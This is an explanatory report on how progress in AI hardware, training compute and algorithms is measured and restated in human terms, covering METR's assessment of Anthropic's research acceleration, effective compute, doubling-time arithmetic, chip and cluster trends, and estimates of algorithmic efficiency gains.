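# How the pace of algorithmic and hardware progress in machine learning is measured and compared with human timescales

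## What is measured, and which human timescales it is compared with

Machine-learning systems improve when developers train them with more computing power, use better methods, or feed them better data. Researchers who study the pace of AI try to measure how fast each of these inputs is improving and how fast the systems' abilities are growing as a result. Forecasters, companies and governments use these rates to judge how soon a given ability might arrive, and often restate them in human terms, as years of past research or hours of skilled work.

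A typical statement of this kind comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR examined internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and concluded that the company "has made roughly two years of historical progress over the last year" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

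METR measured growth on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one score per model. The claim is therefore about test scores, and it matters whether a ten-point gain high on the scale represents as much improvement as one lower down. The "historical" period also differs between METR's statements. Its general conclusion compares the pace of October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), while the METR sentence quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* compares the past year with October 2023 to October 2025. Infobae reports that METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. METR was confident that faster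 growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, a judgement that requires separating the effect of computing power from everything else that improves a model.

### Compute, algorithms and capability

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, a process that repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until they fit the example data. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates training compute at six FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed rather than the total amount of computation.

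Training compute is worth tracking because performance depends on it in a regular way. Developers can train a series of ever larger models by the same method and record the loss of each, an error score for how badly it predicts text that it has not seen. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law, and its simplest form is

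loss = k × C⁻ᵇ

where C is training compute and k and b are constants fitted to the data. With b = 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, every tenfold increase in C cuts the loss by about 11%, and it does so whether the step runs from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Equal ratios of compute buy equal proportional improvements, which is why people in this field count in factors and logarithms. The law covers loss, however. How a lower loss turns into the ability to debug a program or prove a theorem is a much looser matter.

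Hardware progress, growth in training compute and algorithmic progress are easy to confuse. Hardware progress means that chips do more operations per second, per dollar or per watt. It is one reason training compute grows, but a company can also buy more chips or run them for longer. Algorithmic progress means that a developer reaches the same performance with fewer FLOP. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the capabilities index, gives the example of the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network that processes text one step at a time) to transformers, the design behind current language models. According to the post, "algorithmic" is probably a misnomer, because better training data also lowers the compute requirement and may account for most of the gain.

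A capability gain is an improvement in what a system can do, and it need not closely track algorithmic or hardware progress. A company can raise capability without any new ideas by spending more, or it can use a real algorithmic advance only to make a model of the same ability cheaper.

### Effective compute

To put compute and algorithms on one scale, picture a chart with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side. One training method traces one rising line. A better method traces a line further to the left, because it reaches any given capability with, say, a third of the FLOP. Read horizontally, the shift is a saving. Read vertically, at a fixed budget, it is extra capability, and the old method would have needed three times the budget to get there. Researchers therefore often treat the better method as if it had enlarged the budget, and define effective compute as

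E = A × C

where C is physical training compute and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, on which A = 1. The unit of E is still the FLOP, but a FLOP valued at what it would have achieved with the reference date's methods.

The definition works only if the two lines on the chart are parallel, meaning that the new method saves the same factor of compute at every budget. Otherwise, no single A exists. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network is active for each token. The design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵, so any value of A quoted for it would need to include the scale.

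Where a single A will do, the arithmetic is simple. E is a product, so yearly growth factors multiply and their logarithms add. Suppose that C grows fivefold in a year and A threefold. (These are round numbers for the sake of the example; published estimates of A in particular are very uncertain.) Effective compute then grows 15-fold:

ln 15 = ln 5 + ln 3, or 2.71 ≈ 1.61 + 1.10

Compute accounts for 1.61 of the 2.71, or about 59% of the logarithmic growth, and algorithms account for the other 41%. These shares must be calculated from logarithms because the growth factors, 5 and 3, multiply. Dividing each factor by their sum, 8, would not give meaningful shares.

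This split determines how much faster algorithms must improve for total progress to speed up while compute keeps growing at the same rate. Doubling the total logarithmic growth gives 5.42, or a factor of 225 a year. Compute still contributes 1.61, so algorithms must contribute 3.81. That means A must grow 45-fold a year instead of threefold, about 3.5 times its old logarithmic pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does the same calculation for Anthropic and gets roughly 2.5 to 3 times, which the formula gives if algorithms supply between half and two thirds of the original growth.

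Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, treats effective compute as the measure of overall capability, while METR's doubling refers to the slope of a benchmark index. The two measures agree only if the index rises by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in E, which has to be checked empirically.

### Doubling times, and two kinds of fast growth

Many sources give a doubling time instead of a yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every m months grows by a factor of 2^(12/m) in a year, so a doubling time of 8 months gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8x a year. A yearly factor g converts to a doubling time of m = 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. The threefold growth in the example above is therefore a doubling every 7.6 months, the fivefold growth a doubling every 5.2 months, and the 15-fold growth a doubling every 3.1 months.

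| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4x | 2.8x |
| 12 months | 2x | 8x |
| 8 months | 2.8x | 23x |
| 6 months | 4x | 64x |
| 4 months | 8x | 512x |
| 3 months | 16x | 4,096x |

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. After three years, progress that doubles every 6 months is almost a factor of three ahead of progress that doubles every 8 months. The phrase "twice as fast" is also ambiguous, because it can mean halving the doubling time or doubling the yearly growth factor. If the doubling time is 8 months, the yearly factor is 2.8x. Halving the doubling time to 4 months squares that factor to 8x, while doubling the factor gives only 5.7x.

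Every row of the table describes constant exponential growth, in which the quantity grows by the same factor each year and follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart. This growth is fast, but it is not accelerating, or superexponential, in the sense that matters to forecasters, which requires the factor itself to rise and the line to bend upward. For example, if the first doubling takes 8 months and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, four doublings take about 22 months, instead of 32 at a constant rate. This formula gives infinitely many doublings by month 32, so no real quantity can follow it all the way, and a forecast built on such a curve depends heavily on when it stops applying.

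Accelerating growth and constant-rate growth are hard to tell apart early on. After 14 months, the accelerating series in this example has grown 4x and the constant-rate series 3.4x, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. The pace can also change in other ways. The level may jump once and then grow at its old rate, or the growth rate may rise from one constant value to another.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared several such shapes by fitting each to part of the record and testing how well it predicted the rest. On three of four capability metrics, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up relative to a single straight line fitted from 2023 onward. Across those three metrics, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer, and another to all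 other models. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump, followed by a slope two to three times as steep. This is good evidence that progress has become faster, but much weaker evidence that it will keep accelerating.

### Three human timescales

The two years in METR's finding are calendar years of past research, from a period when people did most of the work. The amount of effort in such a year varies. Cotra points out that the human workforce and the supply of computing power were both growing at the time, and that this growth offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas well enough to keep the pace roughly steady. A "year of progress" therefore includes the effects of that growth, even when someone applies the unit to another period.

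Evaluators use hours of skilled work to measure how difficult a task is. They time or estimate how long a competent person needs for it, then test whether an AI system can complete it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) states that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold rise, or a doubling in under eight months.

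OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's own research work in the same way. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. An agent might take ten minutes or two days to finish a task that takes a person four hours. Human hours also don't capture all of a task's difficulty. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

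The remaining timescale is the working time that researchers get out of a calendar day. Cotra estimates, with much uncertainty, that AI may now speed up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, as if each of them lived through ten days for every day outside. She distinguishes this from giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people do not get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put their gain at about 12 times. Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd was sceptical of an earlier figure of 4 times and cited a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

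Even a reliable figure for working time would have to be converted into a pace of progress before it could be compared with calendar time, and the proposed conversions differ widely. In Cotra's rough model, a labour uplift of about 10 times doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the uplift it then observed, or roughly 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this, and predicts that researchers working 40 times as fast would much more than double the pace. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of uplift. The 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported is about enough to double the pace in Cotra's model, but less than a third of what Anthropic's earlier estimate requires.

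## Hardware: how fast computing power grows

People often use "hardware progress" to mean buying more chips as well as making better ones. The yearly growth factor ranges from about 1.3x to more than 3x depending on what they count, and growth in spending on chips accounts for most of the difference.

### Transistors, chips, dollars and watts

Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors (microscopic switches) on a chip doubles at a steady interval, which he put at two years in 1975. This pattern, known as Moore's law, describes manufacturing, and AI chips have fallen behind it. Nvidia's flagship AI chip of 2016, the P100, has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres. Its 2022 flagship, the H100, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres. The number of transistors per square millimetre rose 3.9-fold in those six years, doubling about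 every three years. More recent gains are smaller. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, advertises only about 15% higher density for its 2-nanometre process, introduced in 2025, than for its 3-nanometre process of 2023.

Chip speed has grown much faster than transistor density. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that FLOP per second per chip has grown about 1.6x a year since 2015. The H100 costs six times as much as the P100 and does 17 times as much computation per dollar, so it is roughly 100 times as fast. More transistors account for a factor of about 5. The remaining factor of about 20 came from circuits specialised for the multiplications that neural networks need, from shorter number formats, and from a higher power draw.

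Computation per dollar has grown more slowly, because each generation of chips has cost more than the last. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 1.3x a year. The growth from the P100 to the H100 was 1.6x a year, so the choice of endpoints matters a lot. A rate of 1.3x a year isn't fast by historical standards. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports Epoch AI data in which the price of computing fell by a factor of hundreds of billions between 1940 and 2001, an improvement of more than 50% a year. The comparison is rough, because that series covers general-purpose computers.

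Epoch AI gives two inconsistent figures for improvement in chips' energy efficiency. One is about 40% a year, which would double efficiency in 2.1 years. The other is a doubling every 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. An example on the same page implies 32% a year, since Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020. A little over 30% is probably the safer estimate. Computation per dollar improves at almost the same rate, so the power drawn by a dollar's worth of chips has stayed roughly flat, and a company that doubles its spending on chips also needs about twice the electricity.

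### Clusters and the world's stock of chips

Frontier models train on thousands of chips at once, so the largest clusters matter more to AI developers than any single chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) tracked the leading clusters from 2019 to 2025. Their performance at 16-bit precision grew 2.5x a year, their hardware cost 1.9x and their power requirement 2.0x. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 1.3x a year (2.5/1.9), which agrees with the trend for individual chips. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for 70% of the growth in cluster performance and cheaper computation for the other 30%.

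The leading cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed around 300 megawatts. Its successor Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Power therefore grew slightly more than 2x a year, so the trend that Pilz and colleagues measured has held. They calculated that if all their trends continued to June 2030, the leading cluster would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

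Analysts measure the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. The stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. Sales have grown more slowly than the stock. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at 2.5x a year, the stock's growth will slow towards 2.5x too, because the older chips will become a negligible part of the total.

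| Measure | Period | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre, P100 to H100 | 2016–2022 | 1.26x | 37 months |
| FLOP per second per dollar | since the early 2010s | 1.3x | 30 months |
| FLOP per second per watt, leading clusters | 2019–2025 | 1.34x | 28 months |
| FLOP per second per chip | since 2015 | 1.6x | 18 months |
| Hardware cost of the leading cluster | 2019–2025 | 1.9x | 13 months |
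| Power needed by the leading cluster | 2019–2025 | 2.0x | 12 months |
| FLOP per second of the leading cluster | 2019–2025 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| World stock of AI computing power | since 2022 | 3.3x | 7 months |

### Where a fivefold rise in training compute comes from

Recent estimates put growth in the training compute of the largest models at about 5x a year, twice the growth factor of the clusters. The compute of a training run is a product:

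C = N × P × U × T

N is the number of chips, P the peak speed of each, U the utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieves) and T the length of the run in seconds.

Suppose a company trained last year's model on 20,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, for 60 days at 40% utilisation. That comes to about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This year it has 31,250 chips, each 1.6 times as fast, which matches the 2.5-fold growth that Pilz and colleagues found. At the same utilisation and run length, the new model would get about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach five times last year's total, the company would have to run the cluster for 120 days.

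| Source of growth | Factor | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.6x | 0.47 | 29% |
| More chips | 1.56x | 0.45 | 28% |
| Longer run | 2x | 0.69 | 43% |
| Total | 5x | 1.61 | 100% |

Faster chips also cost more, so part of the 29% of growth attributed to them comes from higher spending. The same fivefold growth can instead be divided between spending and cheaper computation. The cluster costs 1.9 times as much and the company uses it for twice as long, so the run costs 3.8 times as much. Cheaper computation accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3. By this accounting, about 83% of the logarithmic growth comes from spending and 17% from cheaper computation.

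The doubling of run length in this example is the growth that the cluster trend doesn't explain. Real companies may instead have trained on a larger share of their chips, raised utilisation, switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, or built clusters faster than average. Any growth that did come from longer runs cannot last. A run that doubles in length every year goes from 60 days to 480 in three years, and the company would then be finishing a model with old methods on old chips.

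OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year once better efficiency is included, so added power accounts for about four fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Spending on compute has risen at a similar pace, by 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These spending figures don't measure training compute, since both companies spend much of the money on running models for customers.

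There is little direct evidence on the newest models because the developers of closed models rarely disclose training compute. The ten latest publications that Epoch AI listed in early December 2026 include new figures for chip sales and company spending, but no training-compute estimate for a closed frontier model from that year. The fivefold rate describes earlier models and may not hold for those of 2026.

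### What a FLOP rating leaves out

All of these rates count operations equally, regardless of how many bits each number has. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes less circuitry and data movement than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, and as a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. Someone who compares an old chip's 16-bit rating with a new chip's 4-bit rating will therefore find a fourfold gain that comes from the shorter numbers, not from better manufacturing. The gain is real if models still train or run well with the shorter numbers, and over the past decade they mostly have. But common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room for further cuts, so future growth in speed per chip will have to come from other sources.

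The ratings are also peak values, as *Transformative AI and Compute* points out. A chip reaches its rated speed only when data arrive in time to keep its arithmetic units busy, and large training runs commonly achieve roughly 30% to 50% of that speed. A company that raises its utilisation from 30% to 45% gets 50% more computation from the hardware it already owns, and this gain does not appear in chip sales figures.

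Memory is the biggest problem once a model is in use. To produce each token, the chip must read the model's active parameters from memory. One read can serve many users if the chip processes their requests together, but it must read each user's cache (the stored intermediate results for the text so far) separately. With long texts, the chip reads more cache data than parameters, and its arithmetic units sit idle while they wait. An older report, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity doubled about every 4 years and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) about every 4.1. At those rates, speed grows about 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth only about 5-fold.

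Even one machine has no single correct speed, because its output depends on how many requests it serves at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites tests in which Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, 61 times the 804 it produced with five. But with 1,536 requests, each user got only about 32 tokens per second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five, each user got 161 tokens per second, and the first token nearly always came within a fifth of a second.

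### An index for running models

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index in November as an alternative to counting FLOP. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once during inference (running a finished model) when the model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. Each request in the modelled workload has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones (ixbt.com, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). The result depends on memory size, memory bandwidth and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic speed.

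Some chips compare very differently by this index than by peak speed. Nvidia's GB300 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit FLOP per second, but Nexithon Technologies reports that it has about 25 times the capacity by the index. According to ixbt.com, the GB300 has about 8 times the capacity of an H200, which implies that an H200 has about three times the capacity of an H100. The H200 and H100 have the same peak speed, and the H200 differs mainly in having more and faster memory. Connections between chips also matter. The GB300 has about 1.9 times the capacity of the B300, although both use the same silicon, because Nvidia links GB300s in groups of 72 and B300s in groups of eight.

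The growth rate also depends on how capacity is measured. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales and finds that, from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 5.5 and 8.7 months. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, B300 and GB300, explain most of the difference, since they made up 50% of the computing capacity but 73% of the inference capacity.

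The 4.6-fold growth in the stock of inference capacity over the year was probably unusually fast. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the stock's growth should slow. Epoch AI's model also gives a smaller gain per chip for the next generation, about 2.2 times from the GB300 to Vera Rubin, compared with 8 times from the H200 to the GB300.

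It is less clear how accurate the index is. The 90% interval for the 4.6-fold growth, 4.2 to 5.1, covers uncertainty about which chips were sold and in what numbers, but not errors in the model of how chips perform. ixbt.com reports that when Epoch AI checked the index against the open model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If other chips fall short by the same factor, the ratios would not change. However, software for newer chips is often less mature, so the index may overstate their performance for a while.

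Measured tests also point to large gains, though of different sizes. At 70 tokens per second for each user, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost per million tokens at $0.04 on the B300 and $0.01 on the GB300, a wider gap than the 1.9-fold difference in the index. On a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, the GB300 supported 57.5 agents per chip and the H200 supported 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. This is a ratio of 41, compared with 8 in Epoch AI's model. The benchmark counts only agents that get answers fast enough, according to its maker, Artificial Analysis, and an older chip that barely meets the required speed scores very badly. Agent workloads also differ substantially in how much computation they need per unit of memory, as *Heterogeneous Computing*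 (2026) notes, so a different workload would give another ratio.

### How quickly supply can respond

A company can decide in a day to spend more on computing, but the hardware takes much longer to produce. Designing a chip is one of the shorter steps. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, took nine months from the start of detailed logic design to the finished layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*. Building a plant to make such chips typically takes three to four years. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024.

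Data centres are quicker to build, with a large site typically taking one to three years. xAI got the original Colossus running in about four months in 2024 by moving into a disused factory in Memphis. Getting electricity can take longer than constructing the building. Power plants that started up in the United States in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection almost five years earlier. Such delays are one reason some AI companies generate their own power on site.

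Advanced packaging (joining processor and memory into one unit) and high-bandwidth memory limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, not the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The three main makers of that memory have sold their capacity through 2027, Tom's Hardware reports, and the head of one of them, SK hynix, expects 2027 to be the worst year of the shortage. The supply of AI chips for the next year or two therefore depends largely on factories that already exist or are under construction, even if research suddenly speeds up, so compute may also limit how fast automated research can go.

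AI computing capacity could grow so fast after 2022 partly because the industry didn't have to wait for new factories. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that the industry was already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could shift that capacity to AI. It can make that shift only once. The article also says that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the beginning of 2022. That looks too high, since growth of 3.3x a year until the middle of 2026 gives a factor of about 200, but the argument about shifting capacity doesn't depend on the number.

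A single supplier can still grow faster than the overall trend. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, as the number of chips rose by about 65% and the chips became more powerful on average. A single AI company can also grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI did this in 2025, when its computing power grew about 4x and the world stock about 3x. This is no longer possible once the leading companies use most of the world's computing power.

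Growth in AI chip sales ultimately depends on total spending, which cannot keep up its recent pace indefinitely. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will rise from $770 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of about 30% or slightly more. With computation per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year, that buys about 1.7 times as much new computing power as the year before, far less than the recent 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales. Cloud companies can close part of the gap by putting more of their budgets into AI chips, and spending by other buyers may grow faster.

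## Algorithms: how fast the compute needed for a given result falls

Growth in computing power explains only part of the improvement in AI systems. Researchers cannot count the rest directly, as they can count chips, so they usually estimate it as a residual. They measure how much the systems improved, subtract the improvement expected from extra training compute alone, and attribute what remains to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this residual to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to additional workers and machines. The residual includes every error in the other measurements, so results vary widely with the assumptions used. Central estimates range from less than 2x to about 60x a year.

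The most direct method is to pick a result and record how much training compute developers needed to reach it in successive years. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classification in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, had fallen 44-fold.

This method is very sensitive to the chosen result. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how quickly the compute needed for several levels of accuracy fell. It halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.67 months for 88%. The figure for 88% would mean a fall of about 250,000x a year, which is absurd as a general rate. Probably only a few recent networks had reached that level, so tiny differences in their dates and compute determined the estimated rate. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one statistical model to about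 a hundred networks at all levels of accuracy. They found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*.

### A scaling law with a time term

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to text, and their result of roughly 3x a year became the standard figure. They started from a scaling law that splits compute into the size of the model and the amount of training text:

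loss = L₀ + p/Nᵅ + q/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term as the training text grows. Researchers fit the constants p, q, α and β to data.

This law has no date in it. A model from 2013 and a model from 2023 with the same N and D would get the same loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues therefore multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with time:

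loss = L₀ + p/(N × e^(gt))ᵅ + q/(D × e^(ht))ᵝ

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. If g is positive, a model with N parameters performs as well as a larger model would have at the reference date. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the combined gain in algorithmic efficiency, the A in the formula for effective compute, is e^((g + h)t). The compute requirement halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, the compute requirement would halve every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

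To estimate these rates, they collected published results and ran some tests of their own. The resulting data covered about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training text, publication date and loss on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, an older standard collection of text. The main analysis used at most three models per paper, since models from one paper tend to share the same methods. They tried about 90 variants of the equation and judged each by how well it predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. Their preferred variant drops L₀, which the data were too noisy to determine.

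In this variant, the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. Pooling the ten best variants gave a halving time of 7.8 months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also estimated that the switch to the transformer alone cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 7, equal to roughly two years of gains at the average rate.

The paper's preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, while the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A lower confidence level should make the interval narrower, so the difference must come from the data or the analysis. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, 2026) restates the wider interval as 1.5x to 64x a year, labels it a 95% interval, and attributes the extra width to updated data.

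The narrower interval corresponds to 1.8x to 5.3x a year. This is close to the 2x to 6x range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so readers of that report see far less uncertainty than the later analysis found. The lower limit is nearly the same in both versions, but the upper limit is twelve times as high in the later one. The evidence therefore constrains the slowest plausible rate of progress much more tightly than the fastest.

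The equation has a variable for the date but none for the quality of a method. The time term therefore includes the effect of everything that improved over the years apart from N and D, such as new architectures, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training) and cleaner training text. It would also include the effect of any tendency among researchers to choose more favourable test settings, although Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues think the gains are too large for this to explain. Hardware doesn't affect the estimate, because N and D are the same whatever chips the developer uses. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, in which developers then teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

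The time term also assumes a constant rate of progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested this by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was slightly faster after most of these years, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, and they did not consider this strong evidence of a speed-up.

If the estimated rate held from 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as about 22,000 times as much compute. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms supplied 42% of the growth in effective compute and physical compute 58%. No comparison of models in the data shows a saving close to 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found savings of less than 100-fold at small scales. They attribute much of the gap to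 improvements whose effect depends on scale.

### When better algorithms go with bigger budgets

The time term implies that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms, which is false. Whitfill (2025) shows how this could distort the estimate in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

For simplicity, suppose that only data matter. On a logarithmic scale, the loss then falls with the amount of text at a rate β and with the date at a rate β × h, where h is the rate of algorithmic progress. The fit estimates both slopes, and dividing the slope for the date by the slope for text gives h. If the developers with the best algorithms in any given year also use the most text, their losses are low partly because of the algorithms, but the fit attributes the whole difference to the text. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimate of h is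 too low. If those developers use less text than their rivals, extra text looks less useful than it is, and the estimate of h is too high.

Companies with the largest datasets could plausibly have either better or worse methods than their competitors. Companies that can assemble the largest datasets may also employ the best engineers. But a company with much better methods can lead the market without a huge dataset, so it has less reason to pay for one.

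Whitfill used artificial data to test how large this bias could be. He took the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, generated losses with progress set at 45% a year, and applied the standard method to them 1,000 times for each level of correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size. The method estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume, so they show that the bias can be large but not how large it is in the real data.

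One comparison hints that selection bias makes progress look faster than it was. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection bias explains the whole gap, they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Applied to both data and parameters, this correction would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill calls the calculation very much a first pass, because the experiments differ from the 2024 analysis in many other ways. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

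A halving time of six years is also hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, scores substantially higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same compute to train. Comparing OpenAI's non-reasoning models on that test suggests a gain of 2x to 5x a year. A ninefold correction therefore looks too large, though the bias may be real.

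### Estimates from capability scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate compute from algorithms by first looking at models that share a training method. They calculated capability scores from 38 benchmarks by the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that

capability = s × ln C + u

where C is training compute, s is how much capability rises with compute, and u is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. They estimated s from three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Each generation contains four models of different sizes that Meta trained in the same way, so differences in capability within a generation should come from compute. The average value of s was 0.168.

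With s known, they could calculate u for every model whose training compute they could estimate. Among the most capable models at each date, u rose by 0.297 a year. At constant capability, ln C therefore falls by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, a year, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year.

The result depends heavily on s, a small denominator. The Llama 2 models give s = 0.20 and a fall of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give s = 0.12 and a fall of 20x a year. Including statistical error, the estimates range from 1x to 50x. The paper doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 is so different. Following the models with the highest u at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives a fall of about 9x a year, with a range of 3x to 40x.

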